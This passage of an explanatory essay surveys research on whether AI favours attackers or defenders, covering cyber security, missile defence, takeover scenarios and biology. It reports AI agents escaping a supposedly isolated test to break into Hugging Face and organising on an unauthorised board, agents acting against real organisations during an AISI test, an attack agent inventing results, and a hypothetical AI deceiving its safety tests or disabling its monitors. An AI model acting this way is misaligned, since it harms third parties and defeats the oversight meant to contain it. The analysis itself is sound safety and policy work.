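| 0.5 | 25 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.9 | 9 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of usable flaws starts to fall once each side finds more than half of all the flaws in a program. But one flaw may be enough to break in, so a defender that finds nine flaws in ten is still almost certain to lose. The problem is worse in large programs. With 10,000 flaws, the attacker succeeds nearly every time even when each side finds 999 flaws in 1,000, and each side has to find all but one in 100,000 before the attacker's chance falls to 10 per cent. The model therefore supports the hope that defenders will eventually win, but this could take a long time.

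Automation could make that happen sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. Suppose each side finds only one flaw in a hundred, but the defender has a 90 per cent chance of having found each flaw the attacker finds. The attacker's chance of success then drops from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Human searchers seem to find the same flaws much less often. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws defenders find, in which case fixing them barely slows attackers down. They say the best study of the question supports his argument but doesn't settle it.

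### When the pattern fails

The defender can't fix every flaw if one of the 100 is in a device that nobody can update. Better search tools then make the attacker more likely to find that flaw but don't help the defender fix it. If each side has a 0.999 probability of finding any given flaw, the unfixable one raises the attacker's chance of success from about 10 per cent to more than 99.9 per cent.

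Slow fixes cause a milder version of the problem. In the preprint *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), an attacker doesn't attack if the defender's rate of finding flaws, multiplied by its rate of repairing them, reaches a threshold. The threshold is higher if the target is more valuable, and lower if attacks cost more. For example, if the threshold is 12 and the defender finds flaws at a rate of 3 and repairs them at a rate of 1, the attacker succeeds half the time. Doubling the repair rate reduces this to 29 per cent, and quadrupling it prevents the attack.

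In the same model, attackers may search harder to keep up as the defender gets better at finding flaws. A rise in attempted attacks is therefore poor evidence that defence is losing.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws during the contest, although developers constantly do. Suppose developers add 10 flaws a month to a program, and at the end of each month defenders fix half of the flaws in it. The number left unfixed will settle at 10. If AI lets developers write so much code that they add 100 flaws a month, and lets defenders fix 90 per cent, the number will settle at about 11, leaving defenders slightly worse off even though they fix a much larger share.

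*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), another preprint, models what happens as new flaws and new attackers keep arriving. In the model, defenders with a fixed budget do best when they balance finding flaws against patching them. To isolate AI's effects on attackers and defenders, the paper holds the rate of new flaws constant, so it leaves out the possibility that AI-written code will introduce more of them.

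The two sides may also have very different budgets. If attackers find 50 per cent of the 100 flaws and a small hospital finds 1 per cent, the attackers are virtually certain to get in. If a bank finds 99.9 per cent and its attackers find 10 per cent, the attackers have a 1 per cent chance of getting in. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that are slow to adopt new technology, points out that the advantage for defenders depends on companies investing in defence. Among states, two AI powers could become safe from each other while everyone else becomes easier to attack.

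*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers as using AI partly to wear down defences. In this model, building more defences gives attackers more reason to invest in AI. Spending could then rise on both sides without either gaining much.

### Missiles, drones and new inventions

Missile defence seems to favour attackers however much both sides spend. If a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting, 9 per cent of the missiles get through. About one missile gets through if the attacker fires 10, and about nine get through if it fires 100, even if the ship has ten times as many interceptors. The ship can't simply fire many more interceptors at once, because they would get in each other's way.

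If nuclear missile defence works similarly, larger arsenals on both sides would make it easier for a state that has been attacked to get some warheads through its enemy's defences. This trend would favour the side firing missiles, but it would also strengthen nuclear deterrence and so help several powers to survive.

Drones might be different because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. A defender with enough of them might be able to protect every approach to a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

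Their theory is about having more of something that already exists. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), a shorter article on the website War on the Rocks, contrasts this with the invention of new weapons. For example, the first dreadnought was a new kind of battleship, while the naval race between Britain and Germany that followed was mostly about how many ships each side had. They think the effects of numbers are easier to predict, but accept that AI's greatest impact may come from an invention nobody has foreseen. This seriously limits how well the theory applies to superintelligence, which might produce many such inventions.

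The War on the Rocks article is the best place to start because it has no equations, though a reader can skip the formulas in the journal article and still follow its argument. Both articles are free.

### Tabarrok's claim that the balance rarely changes

Maxwell Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, thinks people overestimate how much the balance shifts in either direction. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet and no country has gained a decisive advantage in cyberspace. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who died in war each year varied a lot between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend.

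He suggests this is because attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers. In a follow-up, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, he adds that defenders respond to new threats. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay up to almost $10 billion to stop them.

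These are good reasons not to assume that attackers will keep every advantage a new weapon gives them. But war deaths are a bad measure of the balance. States can respond to a stronger offence by arming more heavily or avoiding wars, so deaths may stay level even if conquest has become much easier. A flat average can also hide changes in who survives, such as the unification of Japan during the period Tabarrok covers. In a reply to the post, Ben Stewart gives castles, the cannon that made them obsolete, and machine guns as examples of technologies that did shift the balance.

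In another reply, Wei Dai points out that attackers aren't always also defenders, since someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to protect. A commenter called gwern notes that we can't use past deaths to judge the danger of weapons that nobody has built or used, such as nuclear bombs designed to maximise radioactive fallout.

Speed could matter too, even if AI helps both sides equally. Suppose attackers need 30 days to exploit a newly announced flaw. Defenders need five days to write a patch and seven to install it, so they finish with 18 days to spare. If AI makes both exploiting flaws and writing patches 30 times faster, but people still need a week to install the patch, attackers would have about six days to use the flaw. Tabarrok's evidence doesn't rule this out, since human delays may not have mattered while attackers were slow.

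### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom attributes the stable record that Tabarrok describes to luck. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people wanting to destroy everything. By devastation he means at least 15 per cent of the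 world's population dying, or global output falling by more than half for over a decade.

Bostrom's main example is a kind of danger he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb with some glass, metal and a battery. If 100,000 people could do it and one in a thousand wanted to, about a hundred cities might be destroyed. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but physicists did not know that before they investigated. Another kind of danger, "safe first strike", involves only powerful states. If missile submarines had been easy to track and launches hard to detect, each side in the Cold War would have had a strong reason to attack first.

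Bostrom proposes much stronger preventive policing to stop individuals and effective global governance to restrain states. A singleton could provide both, which makes the hypothesis one of the main arguments for a unipolar outcome. Several powers could in principle provide them by treaty, but each would have to police its own people very thoroughly and trust the others to do the same.

Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Tabarrok's evidence can't settle the matter, because if each major invention had a 1 per cent chance of being a black ball, we would still have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 without a disaster. Our chance of getting through 500 would be less than 1 per cent. The hypothesis's weakness is that hardly any evidence could count against it, because the next invention could always be the black ball. It gives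 a reason to examine new technologies carefully, but not to think that AI in particular is a black ball. The article is free and needs no background, and the thought experiment about easy nuclear weapons takes up only its first few pages.

### Whether an attacker needs only one success

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI systems that follow their owners' orders could protect the world from one trying to take over. They argue that if a hostile AI can take over by winning in one domain, such as hacking or biological weapons, good defences in every other domain won't stop it. They call this the "single domain theorem".

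Barten and Martin also think lawful defenders are at a disadvantage. A hostile AI can steal money, blackmail people and copy itself onto other people's servers, while a defensive AI has to obey the law because its owners are responsible for what it does. A private security company can do little outside its clients' networks, and police can act only within their own territory and after somebody has broken the law. An army that acts abroad may start a war. Barten and Martin acknowledge, however, that lawful defenders may have more money, more staff and the help of the authorities.

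Barten says they used AI to help write parts of the post, but wrote about half without it. They describe their table of which domains favour attack as speculative. The post is useful for its arguments, which readers can check, but not as evidence about the balance. In the comments, Seth Herd recommends an earlier post by Steve Byrnes, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), partly because it discusses how to protect nuclear weapons. Both posts are free on LessWrong.

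The theorem is true only because it assumes that winning in one domain is enough, and often it may not be. For example, a pandemic might kill the workers who keep the AI's power supply running. An AI with enough robots to replace them would have less to lose.

Barten and Martin propose addressing the problem with a "Swiss cheese" defence, in which several imperfect layers cover each other's gaps. In their fictional example, an AI passes its safety tests by deception, but separate monitoring systems detect odd network traffic and people shut the AI down. Buterin's defensive technologies could provide further layers.

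An attacker has to get through every layer of defence in a domain but can choose which domains to attack, so extra layers lower its chance of success and extra domains raise it. Suppose there are five domains, each with three layers that independently stop 90 per cent of attacks. An attack in any one domain has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, and an attacker that tries all five has about a 0.5 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If one domain instead has a single layer that stops half of all attacks, the total rises to about 50 per cent. Strengthening the other four would barely reduce that figure, so defenders should usually spend on the weakest domain first.

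A layered defence can therefore work even if the attacker needs only one success, but the low figure depends on the layers failing independently. If an AI had a 5 per cent chance of disabling all the monitoring at once, it would have at least a 5 per cent chance of success however many layers there were. Repeated attempts also raise the risk. A hundred attempts, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of success, would give a 39 per cent chance of at least one success, unless defenders caught and stopped the attacker after an early failure.

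The legal argument is strongest for private companies. Governments can change their laws in an emergency, though perhaps not quickly enough. The argument is weak for conflicts between great powers, because no higher authority can enforce laws on them.

Herd thinks these defences would work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that could invent new kinds of attack, so they would provide only "months to years" of safety. Barten replied that people imagine AI systems of very different strength and might agree about the balance if they first agreed on a scenario.

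## Attack and defence with current AI systems

Nobody can test how well the world would hold out against a superintelligence, but people already use AI to break into computers and to protect them. Researchers have also tested whether it helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. Cyber security and biology have the most evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and cyber security has far more than biology.

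### What an attack costs

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that the balance is meaningful only for a particular operation between particular opponents. For each side, she subtracts what it has to spend on the operation from what it stands to gain. She is responding to the assumption, held by many policymakers, that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace because breaches are so common.

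Most of the spending is on skilled people: hackers who find flaws, administrators who look after computers, and engineers who understand the machines those computers control. A well-run organisation can therefore make attacks harder without new technology, by checking its software for common errors and keeping it up to date. Slayton thinks poor management has caused most failures of cyber defence.

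Her main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme. She estimates that it probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran and delayed the programme by less than three months. The attackers had to know exactly how Iranian engineers ran their centrifuges. Little of that knowledge was on any computer, so they needed human spies. Both sides valued the nuclear programme at much more than they spent, so high costs may not deter a determined state. The costs of a secret operation are hard to know, and this is only one case.

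Slayton wrote before AI could do much hacking, but her argument suggests where AI would help most. Suppose stealing a company's data costs $1 million, all spent on hackers, while sabotaging a factory costs $50 million, with $10 million spent on hackers and the rest on spies and engineers. If AI makes hacking ten times cheaper, the cost of the theft falls by 90 per cent and the cost of the sabotage by only 18 per cent. A state that wants to overrule its rivals has to do more than steal their data, so cheaper hacking may change crime and spying well before it changes the number of independent powers.

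Slayton also points out that a state may break into a rival's network just to learn what attacks are coming, and the rival can't tell this from preparation for an attack. This is Jervis's problem of telling offence from defence, and it may be harder to solve here than it was for tanks. Slayton's free policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, covers the argument in a few pages and requires no technical knowledge. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a useful next read, finds that scholars tend to think offence has the advantage but have not reached a consensus, and it collects arguments about which way AI might shift the balance.

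### How well AI can attack a network

The best public measurements of attack skill come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In one test, an attacker with a foothold in a simulated company network has to complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. On average, it completed 22 steps and the next best model completed 16.

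A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, which no model had done before. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven earlier models on the same two simulations. It found that models got further when they had more computing power, with no sign of a limit. An attacker can therefore get somewhat better results by paying for more computing power, without waiting for a better model.

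AISI also estimates how fast this skill is growing. It uses known or estimated times for an expert to complete each task, and works out the length of task that each model can complete 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would nearly triple it in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which would mean almost sixfold growth in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of even the faster trend.

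The direction of progress is clear, but its exact rate is uncertain. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test was too easy to show its limits. AISI had timed human experts on little more than a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the others. It also capped the computing power for each attempt, so the results are comparable across models but understate what the models can do.

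### Why attack skill does not show which side gains

The simulated networks had no defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't be sure that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and in May it was still developing simulations with active defences. Alarms could matter a good deal, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March that attacks by the models of the time were fairly easy to detect.

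Even a test against good defences would measure only the attacking side. A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for defenders, and the result depends on how many defenders use it and how quickly they act. The number of successful attacks also depends on how many are attempted and what share succeed, and a test of a model's skill can't measure either. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year and 10 per cent succeed. Defenders then use AI to halve the success rate, but AI also makes attacks so much easier that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year. Successful attacks still rise from 10 to 50 a year.

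Records of real attacks provide a little evidence about the balance between attack and defence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the detailed work, but only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The AI also exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the attacks seen so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched software and default passwords.

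### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, without anyone asking them to. OpenAI had been testing the cyber skills of several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated, but the agents got out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

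The break-in partly answers the objection that AISI's simulations are too easy, since Hugging Face was a working company with its own security. But one success doesn't show how often such attacks would fail, and the agents had an unusual amount of computing power. Breaking into a company's servers is also a long way from disabling a state, let alone its nuclear forces.

The timing also matters for deterrence. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If a developer can take a week to learn that it has attacked somebody, a government hit by an AI attack might easily blame the wrong country, or refuse to believe that it was an accident.

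Woodward and Rogoyski dislike press reports that the models had "gone rogue". They say the models did what they were told, which was to find a way through a computer system, and they blame the people who weakened the safeguards and failed to contain the models. They are right that OpenAI was responsible for the containment, but nobody had told the agents to attack another company or to organise themselves in secret, so better instructions might not have been enough. AISI had a similar problem. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

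### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders have used the same models with some success. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser in April 2026 after an early version of Mythos Preview found them. An earlier search with a weaker model had led to 22 fixes. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, but that no human team could have found so many so fast. Mozilla's chief technology officer thinks that flaws are finite and that defenders can eventually find them all. This is the outcome that favours defenders in Garfinkel and Dafoe's scaling model, and it requires Mozilla to fix flaws faster than its programmers add them.

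Firefox has paid staff who can repair what the AI finds, but much of the world's software depends on volunteers. Anthropic has been searching their code too, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The figures below come from Anthropic, except those in the last two rows, which come from an account of its update on longform.social.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, spring 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
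| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious | 6,202 |
| Of these, flaws that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked flaws that were real | 1,587 |
| Checked flaws that were both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that the maintainers had fixed | 75 |

When the AI identified a flaw, it was right about nine times in ten, but people had fixed only 14 per cent of the serious flaws they knew about. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also counts less serious flaws and puts the share fixed at 6 per cent, or 97 of the 1,596 that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

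The programme had been running for only about six weeks, and developers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, so the share should have risen since. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more suspicious. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he calls the low number of fixes "weird" and objects that Anthropic won't release the details others need to check its data. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic does have an interest in making its model look powerful. Mozilla's results are easier to trust because it has shipped the repairs.

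AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week defensive exercise in which several models searched a copy of its own research platform, containing no real data, for misconfigurations. One model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work, which AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed. Finding it cost less than £150 in computing, and the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

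People's time was the larger expense. The simplest method, asking a model to read the source code, produced the most warnings, but many were exaggerated or wrong, and only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which ones mattered. The exercise also tested monitoring systems. A basic commercial one didn't detect the AI, while a more advanced one flagged some of its behaviour. An organisation without good engineers and good monitoring would have got much less out of the same model.

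### Organisations that patch slowly

Many organisations lack basic security measures. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone, cites a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

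Murphy and Stone use two attacks from 2017 to show the harm that can follow when known flaws are not fixed promptly. The WannaCry attack came two months after Microsoft had released the update that would have stopped it. It spread through hundreds of thousands of computers and caused more than $4 billion in losses, though the attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom. In the other case, the credit agency Equifax learned of a serious flaw in March and began repairs at once, but overlooked one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and stole the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax took eleven weeks to notice the break-in. An audit had warned the company about its updating process years earlier.

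Most badly protected organisations have escaped such attacks because skilled hackers are scarce and have better targets. If an attack takes $50,000 of a hacker's time and a small firm's data is worth $20,000, the attack would lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes profitable, although nothing about the firm has changed. AI also helps attackers work out which flaw a published update fixes, so organisations have less time to install the update. And it may remove the habits and reused tools that investigators rely on to identify attackers, so fewer attackers would fear arrest.

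AI could help these organisations too. A program that keeps track of every computer a company owns would probably have found Equifax's forgotten application. Murphy and Stone expect defenders to win in the long run, partly because they control their own networks and can watch everything on them. But each company has to fit such tools to its own mixture of old and new systems, which costs money and can take years. Companies also underinvest in security because much of the harm falls on other people, such as the customers whose details were stolen.

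Murphy and Stone's paper is a forecast drawn from surveys and older attacks, and it doesn't count the break-ins AI has caused. One claim already looks dated. In 2025 they thought that writing repairs was not what held most defenders back, because software makers fixed almost all the flaws reported by Google's researchers within the deadline. Project Glasswing suggests that writing repairs does hold defenders back when AI reports thousands of flaws to volunteers. The paper is free, and its cases are easy to follow without a technical background.

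### Who can use the best models

Defenders also differ in which models they can use. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to twelve large technology partners and later to about 150 more organisations. This kept the model from most attackers, but also from most defenders. Defenders without access still benefit when a partner fixes software they also use, if they install the fix.

Governments can also cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner, anywhere, could use its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreigners from Americans, so it switched both models off for everybody. Companies in allied countries lost the models without warning, some while using them. Two weeks later the department exempted some trusted partners from the rule for Mythos, and on 1 July international users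 got Fable back with tighter safeguards.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that this puts whole countries in the position of Murphy and Stone's slow companies. A country's defenders may lose access to the best models while its attackers keep misusing closed models through ordinary commercial accounts, or run open-weight models, which no government can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026. Kimi's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting AISI's 32-step attack, which it finished in one of ten tries, while the strongest closed models finished it six or seven times.

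AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats the gap between open-weight and closed models as the time defenders have to prepare. In tests before Kimi K3, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Four months is plenty of time for a company that installs updates within two weeks, provided the updates have been written. It would not have been enough for Equifax, which went more than four months without noticing that one of its applications needed an update.

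For countries that can't build advanced models, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend running open-weight ones on computers under their own control, at a cost of tens or low hundreds of millions of dollars. These models would be good enough for routine work such as reviewing code and sorting alerts, but they wouldn't match the best attackers. They also accept that the danger is mostly in the future, because basic security failings still account for most break-ins. A country that lost access to every advanced model tomorrow might therefore gain more from installing software updates than from building a data centre. The June withdrawal was too short for us to learn much about how losing access affects security. Woodward and Rogoyski put the paper online as a free draft, without peer review, because events were moving so quickly.

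If they are right about the longer term, unequal access could reduce the number of independent powers without any attack. A middle power that needs American or Chinese models to keep its power grid safe has a strong reason not to offend the supplier.

### Biology

In biology, most of the research is about whether AI could help someone with little training make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a free survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It says that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help with biological weapons. Those results are a sensible reason for caution, but they are not evidence that the models do give such help.

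The results depend a good deal on what researchers measure. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts with AI and the internet were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those with the internet alone. Carrying out such a plan also takes practical laboratory skill, which is hard to learn from text. Slayton made much the same point about Iran's centrifuges.

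Hong and colleagues tested the practical part in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They gave 153 beginners laboratory tasks related to making viruses. Half could use AI models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the main tasks, compared with about 7 per cent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

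This is better evidence than any written test because people had to do the work themselves. But those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other. A trial of this size would probably have missed a doubling of the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent. The group with AI also did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, though not by enough to rule out chance. The models date from the middle of 2025, and no similar trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. It is fair to conclude that the AI of that time did not turn many beginners into competent virologists. The trial is much weaker evidence about today's models, or about people who already have some training.

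These studies also leave out the defender, so they can't show which side gains. There is reason to fear that the attacker does, partly because an attacker doesn't have to prove that a weapon is safe. Medicine is also much slower than software, where a company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. Nearly all of that time went on testing and manufacturing, which AI would speed up much less than design.

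An attacker has to get through every stage of the laboratory work, and companies that make DNA to order can make this harder by refusing suspicious customers. Some defences also work without any knowledge of the particular virus. Cleaner indoor air and good masks, for example, would slow the spread of many airborne diseases. Governments could pay for all of these measures now, before knowing how much AI helps attackers.
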